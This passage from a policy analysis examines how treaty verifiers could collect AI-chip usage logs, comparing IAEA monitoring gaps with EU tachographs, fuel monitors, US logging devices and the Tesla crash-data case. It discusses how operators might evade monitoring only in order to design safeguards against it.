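| On-site storage with hashes sent hourly | The same old records, plus hashes of the 96 million new ones | Only if the operator later hands over the records |

Because the operator can't take back uploaded records, the verifier can show them to other governments on day 41 and warn that the run is more than two-thirds complete. Under the other two arrangements, the verifier can report only that the operator has stopped cooperating.

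Quarterly collection would leave fewer records missing if the last visit had been more recent. If cooperation ends at a random time, the verifier lacks an average of 45 days of records with quarterly visits, or 15 days with monthly visits. But these chips can pass the limit in 12 days, so even monthly collection could easily miss a violation. The IAEA was fortunate that its inspectors had visited two of Iran's enrichment plants just before the attacks.

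None of the three arrangements provides information about what happens after day 40. An operator could also cut the link before starting the run, leaving the verifier with a complete set of innocent records. Any agreement therefore has to specify what happens when reports stop.

A verifier who knows how many chips a site has can at least calculate the most computation they could have done during a gap. At the speed assumed in the example, 100,000 chips could perform about 5×10²⁵ FLOP in six days, the length of the second Zaporizhzhya gap. In 13 days, the length of the first, they could perform 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, just over the treaty's limit. A two-month gap like the one at Chornobyl would be long enough for the whole 58-day run.

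The parties to the treaty could use this calculation to set how long a site may go without reporting before inspectors must visit or the chips must be switched off. For this site, the deadline should be less than 12 days. A site with a million chips could reach the limit in 28 hours, so an inspector would need to be close by, or the operator would need a second connection unlikely to fail at the same time as the first.

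The deadline also has to allow for failures the operator didn't intend. If the operator keeps signed records on site and sends them when the link returns, the verifier can fill the gap, as the IAEA did at Zaporizhzhya. This works only if the operator keeps the records for longer than the outage lasts. Nvidia's monitoring agent keeps 24 hours of readings by default, which would not have covered any of the three Ukrainian gaps.

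When records never arrive, the verifier must decide what to conclude. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access, the agency would be unable to conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. This stops short of accusing Iran of diversion and leaves governments to decide how to respond. An AI treaty could go further and count all unexplained chip time against the operator, but the operator might be punished for records lost to a fire, a war or a broken cable.

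### What early hashes would prove

If the operator starts cooperating again three years later and offers the records from those 40 days, the verifier can use the hashes it received at the time to identify any record changed since.

The chip's signature should also expose an edited record, but by then the operator has had three years of unmonitored access to the hardware. If the operator has extracted a chip's secret key, it can sign false records that look genuine. It still can't change the hashes the verifier already holds, but those cover only the period before day 40, when the operator stopped cooperating and sending hashes.

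Hashes can't replace records that the operator withholds or destroys. The random number that keeps outsiders from guessing a record's contents from its hash also keeps the verifier from guessing them. The verifier would know that the chips had produced 96 million records and when it received their hashes, but not whether the chips had been training a model or sitting idle.

At Karaj, regular hashes from the destroyed camera could have shown roughly how long it had been recording, and would have let the agency check any footage Iran later produced. But the hashes couldn't have restored the footage or shown whether Iran still had it.

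Besides hashes, the site could send hourly totals for all its chips, which would show the verifier that they had performed 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days but not how many jobs they had run. Alternatively, the operator could send the full records encrypted under the earlier scheme, in which any two of the operator, the verifier and a neutral body can unlock them. The operator could still stop sending reports, but the verifier and the neutral body could unlock those already sent. A government that wanted to keep its records as leverage, as Iran did, would probably refuse, so the parties would need to agree on this before any dispute began.

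## Remote and physical download from recorders required in vehicles

The IAEA monitors a limited number of sites, and a government can turn its inspectors away, as Iran did. Road authorities deal with millions of recorders, and no single driver or trucking company can shut the system down. They and the vehicle makers collect data from four kinds of recorder, both over networks and in person:

| Recorder | What it records | Remote collection | Collection in person |
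|---|---|---|---|
| EU tachograph | Drivers' hours, speed and distance | Full download by the company, short radio message to officers | Download from the driver's card or the recorder |
| EU fuel monitor | Lifetime fuel use and distance | Transfer from the car to its manufacturer | Reading at a service or roadworthiness test |
| US electronic logging device | Drivers' hours and location | Internet transfer during an inspection | USB or Bluetooth transfer during an inspection |
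| Crash recorder | The seconds around a crash | Automatic upload by some makers' cars | Download by cable |

### Tachographs in European trucks

EU law limits how long truck and bus drivers may work, because tired drivers cause crashes. They can normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Authorities check that drivers follow these rules using a recorder called the tachograph.

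*Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires a digital tachograph to record distance, speed, time, the driver's identity and activity, and any repairs. The tachograph also logs "events", which may result from attempted fraud, and "faults", which may result from a breakdown. A chip's usage log could make the same distinction, so that an inspector could look at attempts to load unapproved firmware before looking at failed fans.

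The vehicle unit installed in the truck stores the truck's activity under every driver, and each driver has a smart card that stores their own activity in every truck. Someone who falsifies one record has to make it match the other. Training jobs move between chips much as drivers move between trucks, so a verifier could compare a record kept for each job with the records kept by the chips.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010) allows a company to go no more than 28 days between downloads from the driver card and no more than 90 days between downloads from the vehicle unit. According to the preamble, only days with recorded activity count. A truck that works five days a week takes 18 weeks to reach 90 such days, and its driver takes almost six weeks to reach 28.

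The company must download everything except detailed speed data, without losing any records. It must download the card more often than the vehicle unit because the card has less memory. The original digital cards had to hold at least 28 days of activity, while the vehicle unit holds about a year. A rule for chips would likewise have to base the collection interval on how long records last before new ones overwrite them.

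The trucking company therefore collects the records that may be used as evidence against it. It has to keep the files for at least a year and show them to inspectors on request. Each file carries a digital signature, so the company can read it but can't change it undetected.

Many companies download the files remotely. An employee puts the company's smart card into a reader at the office, and the truck's modem connects the tachograph to that reader. The tachograph checks the card and sends the signed files over the mobile network. The company gets its data without waiting for the truck to return to the depot, but the authorities still see the files only when they ask for them.

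A company can also lock its data so that the truck's next owner can't read it, but an inspector can still read all of it with an inspector's card. Cloud companies would need something similar for chips they rent to one customer after another.

### The radio signal that helps officers choose trucks

Tachographs in newer trucks can also send data by radio to a roadside officer while the truck is moving. The signal has a short range and uses the same frequency band as many European toll tags. The tachograph transmits only when it receives a request from the officer's equipment, and each device checks that the other is genuine. If the data looks suspicious, the officer can stop the truck and download the full record.

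The law limits the message to 12 kinds of data. The right-hand column of the table lists what a similar message from an AI chip could contain.

| Data the tachograph sends | Possible equivalent for a chip |
|---|---|
| Latest attempt to breach security | Latest attempt to load unapproved firmware |
| Longest interruption of power | Longest time without power |
| Sensor fault | Failed operation counter or power sensor |
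| Motion data error | Missing or impossible counter readings |
| Vehicle motion conflict | Disagreement between the counter and the power sensor |
| Driving without a valid card | Work with no declared job number |
| Card inserted while driving | Job declared after it started |
| Time adjustments | Changes to the chip's clock |
| Calibration data, with the last two dates | Firmware versions and update dates |
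| Vehicle registration number | Chip identity |
| Recorded speed | Current utilization |
| Exceeding the maximum driving time | Exceeding a computing limit |

Most of these items show whether the tachograph is working properly and whether someone has tampered with it. The message doesn't include the driver's name or the truck's route. Even the full record contains only selected positions, such as those at the start and end of the working day, at border crossings, and after every three hours of driving.

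The officer can compare the recorded speed with the speed of the passing truck. Some drivers put a magnet on the motion sensor so that the tachograph records a rest while the truck is moving. If a truck passes at 80 kilometers an hour and its tachograph reports zero, the officer has good reason to stop it. Newer tachographs also compare the motion sensor's data with satellite positions and report any mismatch as a motion conflict.

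Officers may keep the data only for the roadside check and must delete them within three hours of receiving them, unless the data suggest manipulation or misuse. If the check doesn't confirm that suspicion, the officers must delete the data. They may use the data only to check compliance with the tachograph rules.

The signal can never lead to an automatic fine for the driver or the company. This makes sense because most of the items have innocent explanations, such as a mechanic disconnecting the battery or a sensor wearing out. An officer who wants to penalize someone has to stop the truck and find out what happened.

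Suppose 1,000 trucks pass, 20 of them have manipulated tachographs, and officers have time to stop 20. If the officers choose at random, they will find 0.4 manipulated tachographs on average. If the signal flags 16 of the 20 manipulated tachographs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10, officers who stop 20 of these 26 trucks would find about 12.

In this example, four of the manipulated tachographs send a clean signal, and the officers can find them only by stopping some trucks whose signals show no problem. The regulation expressly allows random checks to continue alongside the radio signal. The signal's usefulness also depends on how much equipment the police have. Member States have had to provide this equipment since August 2024, but only "to an appropriate extent".

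### How the same method could work for chips

The tachograph is a close model for AI chips because it sends only a small message remotely, and the detailed record stays in the vehicle until an officer has a reason to read it. A data center could send one signed status message per chip each day. At an assumed 200 bytes per message, 100,000 chips would send 20 megabytes a day. In export enforcement, a missed message could prompt a visit. Inspectors would also visit after a serious warning, and visit some sites at random.

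These messages would reveal much less than hourly logs. If they left out current utilization, a competitor who intercepted them couldn't follow a training run. They would also avoid China's objection to remote shutdown, because a warning would lead only to a visit.

The last row of the table is the hardest to copy for AI chips. A tachograph can detect a violation because the driving limit applies to one driver, but a limit on training applies to thousands of chips working together. In the earlier treaty example, each of the 100,000 chips has performed only about 10²¹ FLOP when the run reaches the limit of 10²⁶. A chip doing permitted work could perform just as many, so the verifier would have to combine data from many chips to detect the violation.

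A status message is better at revealing that a log is unreliable. That was also the main purpose of the tachograph signal in the original 2014 law, which listed 11 of the signal's 12 items. A 2020 amendment added the item on excess driving time. An operator of AI chips could reasonably fear that a verifier would extend its list too. The EU offers some protection against this, because the European Commission can write the technical rules for smart tachographs but can't use them to make the devices record additional data.

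If an operator makes a false declaration about a run but keeps accurate, untampered logs, status messages might not raise an alarm, and the inspector would find the run only by collecting the full logs.

The deletion rule would also need to change. Police lose little by deleting a message after three hours, because the full record is still in the truck and they can usually stop it. A verifier of AI chips might lose access to the site the next day and would then want every message it had received, so it could agree to delete them only after the next successful inspection.

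The radio signal doesn't need the internet, so the method might also suit some isolated data centers. An inspector could read the messages at the edge of the site without entering the rooms that hold the chips. A classified facility probably wouldn't allow a radio transmitter, but it could show the messages on a screen connected by cable.

### Fuel monitors with two routes for the same data

EU carmakers have to meet targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sell. Laboratories measure those emissions in a standard test, but cars usually emit more on the road. Since 2021, most new cars with an engine have therefore needed a fuel consumption monitor, which records the total fuel the car has used and the total distance it has driven.

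Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/392* (2021), manufacturers get these totals either wirelessly from the car or from dealers and repairers who read them through the diagnostic port during a service. Since May 20, 2023, inspectors have also had to read them at the periodic roadworthiness test. Manufacturers and Member States each report what they collected to the Commission once a year. Owners can refuse to share the data by any of these routes.

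The monitor keeps lifetime totals, which makes missed readings much less harmful. If nobody reads a car's monitor in 2024, the 2025 reading still includes the fuel the car used in 2024. A chip could likewise keep a lifetime count of its operations. An inspector who read the count in January and again in April would know how many operations the chip had performed in between, even if every hourly record was missing. The count wouldn't show when in that period the chip performed them or which other chips took part.

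### How many vehicles each route covered

The published totals don't give a separate figure for the roadworthiness tests:

| Year of collection | Vehicles with data | Source of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 988,231 cars and vans, before cleaning | Manufacturers |
| 2023 | About 7.7 million cars, before cleaning | Manufacturers |
| 2024 | 9,923,272 cars and vans, after cleaning | Manufacturers and 22 Member States combined |

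The 2021 figure, about 10% of the vehicles first registered that year, comes from the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). The 2023 figure comes from *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, a 2026 study by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff for the International Council on Clean Transportation. The study also notes that the EU had not yet published any readings collected by Member States. The European Environment Agency's *Real-world CO2 emissions from new cars and vans, reporting year 2024* (2025) confirms that this earlier dataset used only manufacturers' reports.

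The combined total for 2024 comes from the European Environment Agency, which received data from 58 manufacturers. The increase since 2023 doesn't show how much the roadworthiness tests contributed, because manufacturers also had another year to collect readings.

In the first year, wireless transfer led to large differences in the share of cars from which manufacturers collected data. Jaguar Land Rover had usable data from 43% of its 2021 cars and Ford's German company from 34%, while most other manufacturers had it from less than 5%. The European Commission explains that only a few manufacturers made full use of wireless transfer. The others had to wait for customers to bring their cars in, and few new cars need a repair in their first months.

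Quick collection didn't always produce useful data. About 70% of the vehicles that Volvo reported had driven less than 500 kilometers, too little for a representative average, so the Commission left them out.

Service visits and wireless transfer covered many more cars over time. In the data collected up to 2023, Díaz and colleagues found readings for 41% of the combustion-engine cars first registered in 2021, compared with 13% of those first registered in 2023. The older cars had had more opportunities to send data wirelessly or have it read at a service visit.

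Roadworthiness tests started producing data later because new cars don't need one for several years. EU rules allow a country to wait four years before a car's first test, so a car registered in June 2021 might not need one until June 2025. Taxis need tests sooner. Finnish inspectors started with taxis and planned to include ordinary cars by 2025, according to *Collection of real-time consumption data during periodic vehicle inspections*, a notice from the Finnish inspection company A-Katsastus.

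The small early contribution from roadworthiness tests is therefore weak evidence against physical collection. Nearly every car that stays on the road eventually has to take a test, so the tests could in time collect data from cars that never send any to their manufacturers. But a verifier who needed data on cars in their first year would have to rely on the manufacturers.

### What the second route adds

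Even if a car uploads its data every day, the manufacturer can hold a reading from January 2024 until April 1, 2025, almost 15 months later, before sending it to the Commission. The public waits even longer, since the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026) appeared on September 3, 2026. These delays are short enough for studying trends in emissions, but a forbidden training run would be over long before its logs arrived. An AI law that required chips to upload logs to the vendor would also have to set a deadline for the vendor to pass them on.

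Uneven reporting can also distort the results. In the first year, the petrol and diesel cars with data were about 7% heavier than the average new car, because wireless transfer was more common in heavier models. When Díaz and colleagues weighted the data to match actual registrations, their estimate of the gap between road and laboratory emissions for cars registered in 2023 fell by about three percentage points. A verifier who received uploads only from the newest AI chips could similarly be misled about a data center.

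The best reason to keep both remote and physical download is that one can be used to check the other. The European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans* explains that the agency links all readings of the same car by its vehicle identification number. Suppose a manufacturer reports in December that a car has used 3,600 liters of fuel over 60,000 kilometers, when the monitor shows 4,200 liters. In January, an inspector reads 4,270 liters and 61,000 kilometers. For both readings to be right, the car would have had to burn 670 liters in 1,000 kilometers, so one of them must be wrong.

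Manufacturers may have a growing incentive to report low figures, because the Commission has to publish a method by the end of 2026 for using this road data to adjust each manufacturer's official emissions from 2030. A vendor that both sold and monitored AI chips would have a similar conflict of interest, as Nvidia's fleet monitoring service showed. Occasional readings by an independent inspector would make it risky for the vendor to change the data.

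Comparing a monitor's remote and physical downloads can't reveal that it counts incorrectly, because both copies would contain the same error. Manufacturers therefore have to prove that the monitors are accurate before selling a new model, and again in regular production checks. A verifier could similarly test a chip's counter by running a job with a known number of operations.

Even two simple totals per car can show that an official figure is misleading. The first year's data showed that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their laboratory tests had indicated. Díaz and colleagues put the ratio at about five for those registered in 2023. The gap arose mainly because owners drove on electricity much less than the test assumed.

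Since November 29, 2026, the Euro 7 emissions standard has required new car models to send their fuel data wirelessly to the manufacturer. To limit duplication, the European Union plans to use the same transmission methods for fuel data and exhaust-monitoring data. Roadworthiness inspectors will still be able to read the exhaust monitors through a cable.

### Electronic logging devices in US trucks

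Most US truck drivers who have to record their working hours use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the truck's engine. The ELD records the time, location, engine hours and distance whenever the engine starts or stops, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. The location is accurate to about a mile during work and about ten miles during personal travel.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking, doesn't receive a continuous feed from the recorders in trucks. The trucking company keeps the records for six months, with a backup copy on a separate device. At a roadside inspection, the driver has to provide the records for that day and the previous seven days.

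An electronic logging device (ELD) can transfer its data file over the internet (by web service or email) or locally (by USB or Bluetooth). If the transfer fails, the driver can show the officer the screen or a printout. Even an internet transfer takes place as part of an in-person inspection, and the officer receives data only after asking for it.

An AI inspector could do the same. A 10-gigabit connection could send the verifier 90 days of hourly summaries from 100,000 chips in about a minute and a half. The inspector could watch the transfer and then have the operator disconnect the cable. The verifier would have a full copy outside the country before the inspector left the building, and the site would not need a permanent connection.

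The ELD rules also let a driver add a missing note and let the company suggest changes for the driver to approve, but the device has to keep the original entry. Neither the driver nor the company can normally shorten the driving time that the device recorded automatically. A chip log could handle honest mistakes similarly, by adding a signed correction and keeping the old entry.

A weakness of the US system is that manufacturers certify their own devices. FMCSA lists the devices on its website and can remove those that don't meet the standard. It has removed dozens, including several in 2025, and normally gives trucking companies up to 60 days to replace them. In 2022 it asked for comments on whether to strengthen the certification process, and in December 2025 it announced an overhaul of how it vets devices before listing them.

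The EU checks tachographs more thoroughly before anyone can sell them. A manufacturer needs separate certificates for security, functionality and compatibility with other tachographs, and then approval from a Member State. It must also test the product for new vulnerabilities at least every two years. This takes longer than self-certification, but discovering a bad design after installation is expensive. It would be particularly expensive for AI chips, because replacing 100,000 chips is harder than replacing a small box in a truck's cab.

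A replacement period that works for trucks could also be far too long for a data center. In the treaty example, an operator with 60 days to replace a faulty logging system could complete the 58-day run. When an ELD merely malfunctions, the company normally has eight days to repair it while the driver keeps a paper log. In eight days, the 100,000 chips could perform 6.9×10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the limit of 10²⁶, but a million chips would far exceed it.

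### Crash data and Benavides v. Tesla

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. It records information such as speed and braking in the few seconds around a crash. The EU requires these recorders in new cars, while US law only sets standards for cars that have them. In December 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted a rule that lengthens the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20.

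An investigator normally downloads the data by connecting a cable to the car's diagnostic port or directly to the recorder. US rules require manufacturers to make a tool for reading the data commercially available. The data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so an investigator usually needs that person's consent or a court order. In a lawsuit, each side can have its own expert read the same recorder.

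Tesla's cars also upload crash data to the company automatically. The difference mattered in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

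According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the car collected video and other data from the crash in a single file and sent it to Tesla's servers within about three minutes. The car then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it couldn't find the data when the plaintiffs asked for it.

The plaintiffs' experts later copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered data from it. They also found traces showing that the car had sent the file and Tesla's server had received it. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer acknowledged that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had deliberately hidden the data.

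The upload had left Tesla with the only easily accessible copy of evidence in a case against it, whatever the reason it failed to produce the file. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because they had the car's computer and experts who could recover deleted data. If the computer had burned, they might never have proved that the file existed.

AI chip logs could create the same problem if a server deleted its copy of each record after uploading it to the vendor, because the vendor could then lose the record or deny receiving it. The data center should therefore keep its copy until an independent verifier has one too. It should also keep a signed acknowledgment for each upload as proof that the recipient got the record.

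Automatic upload still has an advantage after a crash, because a car can send its data before being tampered with or scrapped. But the upload can fail. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla received crash data only if the car had a mobile connection and the crash hadn't damaged its antenna. Tesla mostly learned of crashes that had set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA estimated that airbags deployed in 18% of crashes reported to the police, so Tesla's uploads could not give a complete count of crashes.

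### How data centers differ from vehicles

Road authorities can tolerate missing data because there are so many vehicles. If 1% of the roughly 9.9 million vehicles in the 2024 fuel dataset had not reported, the average would hardly have changed, provided the missing vehicles were similar to the rest. A treaty on large training runs might cover only 50 data centers. If one stopped reporting, it could be the one doing a forbidden run, and an accurate average for the other 49 would not reveal it.

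Vehicles also have to use public roads, where police can stop them without entering private property. Cars go to garages for repairs and to test centers for inspections. AI chips usually stay in one guarded building until the operator replaces them. Collecting logs from chips returned for repair wouldn't help much, because so few break down each year. An AI treaty would therefore have to give inspectors a right to enter the building.

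Finally, a driver or small trucking company has little power to resist an inspection. A country can take an unsafe truck off the road, or fine a company or suspend its license, without disrupting the rest of the industry. A large AI company can afford years of legal challenges, and its government may depend on the company's models. When the operator is itself a state, no higher authority can suspend its license. Other countries would have to respond with measures such as trade restrictions or a halt to chip shipments, which are slower and more costly than stopping a truck.
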